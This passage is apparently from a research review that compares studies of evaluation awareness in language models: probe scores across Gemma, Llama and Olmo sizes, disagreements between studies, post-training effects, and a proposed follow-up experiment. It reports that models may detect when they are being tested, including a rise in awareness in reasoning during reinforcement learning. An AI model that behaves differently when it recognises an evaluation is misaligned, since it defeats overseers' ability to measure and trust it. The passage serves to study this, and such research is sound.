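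The fall in Gemma 2's scores is less certain than Manek's results suggest. Nayan and colleagues found a slight rise between the instruction-tuned 2B and 9B models, from 0.687 to 0.707, and a larger one between the base versions, from 0.675 to 0.755. They did not probe the 27B model, where Manek's score was lowest. They also found the 9B model's best layer near the start of the network, while Manek found it near the end. Nayan and colleagues used only a subset of the SAD prompts, which may explain part of the difference. The two studies probably disagree about the same model because of how they measured it, so neither trend is secure.

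The two studies agree closely on Llama 3.2, where AUROC falls from 0.873 to 0.694 in Manek's results and from 0.860 to 0.696 in the other study, so a calculation error is unlikely. But both used SAD prompts and selected the best layer, so they could share a bias. Results from two neighbouring sizes are also weak evidence about larger models.

The behavioural slope of 0.07 measures something different from the probes, so it does not contradict either side's probe results. Across Nayan and colleagues' models, the correlation between the probe score and success at classifying transcripts was −0.11, which is indistinguishable from zero. As models grow, their internal separation of the prompts could therefore stay the same while their ability to identify a test improves.

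The effect of training is better supported than any of the size trends. Nayan and colleagues' comparisons support it, and Heidari and colleagues found that the probe separated the prompts better after the first stage of post-training in both Olmo3 models. Hobbhahn reported that signs of awareness in a model's written reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6% between early and late checkpoints of a single reinforcement-learning run, with no change in model size. Part of an apparent size trend could therefore come from post-training.

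None of the three main studies covers frontier models. Chaudhary and colleagues tested models up to 70B parameters, and the other two studies went up to 32B. Nayan and colleagues quote earlier transcript results of 0.760 for GPT-4.1 and 0.789 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both higher than their best open model's score. These results are consistent with greater awareness in more capable models, but both models are now old, and their developers have not published their sizes.

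Chaudhary and colleagues do not appear to have replied publicly to either later study. Their forum post came before both, and the current version of their paper discusses neither. Other researchers still rely on the original claim. In August 2026, Heidari and colleagues cited it as a reason to expect that evaluation awareness will not decline.

A researcher could settle much of the dispute with existing open models, mainly by running every size of Gemma-3, Qwen2.5 and Llama on the same format-controlled prompts, with one chat template per family and separate prompts for choosing each model's layer. Estimating a separate slope and interval for each family would then show whether the families differ. Testing base and instruction-tuned versions separately would help distinguish the effect of size from that of post-training.
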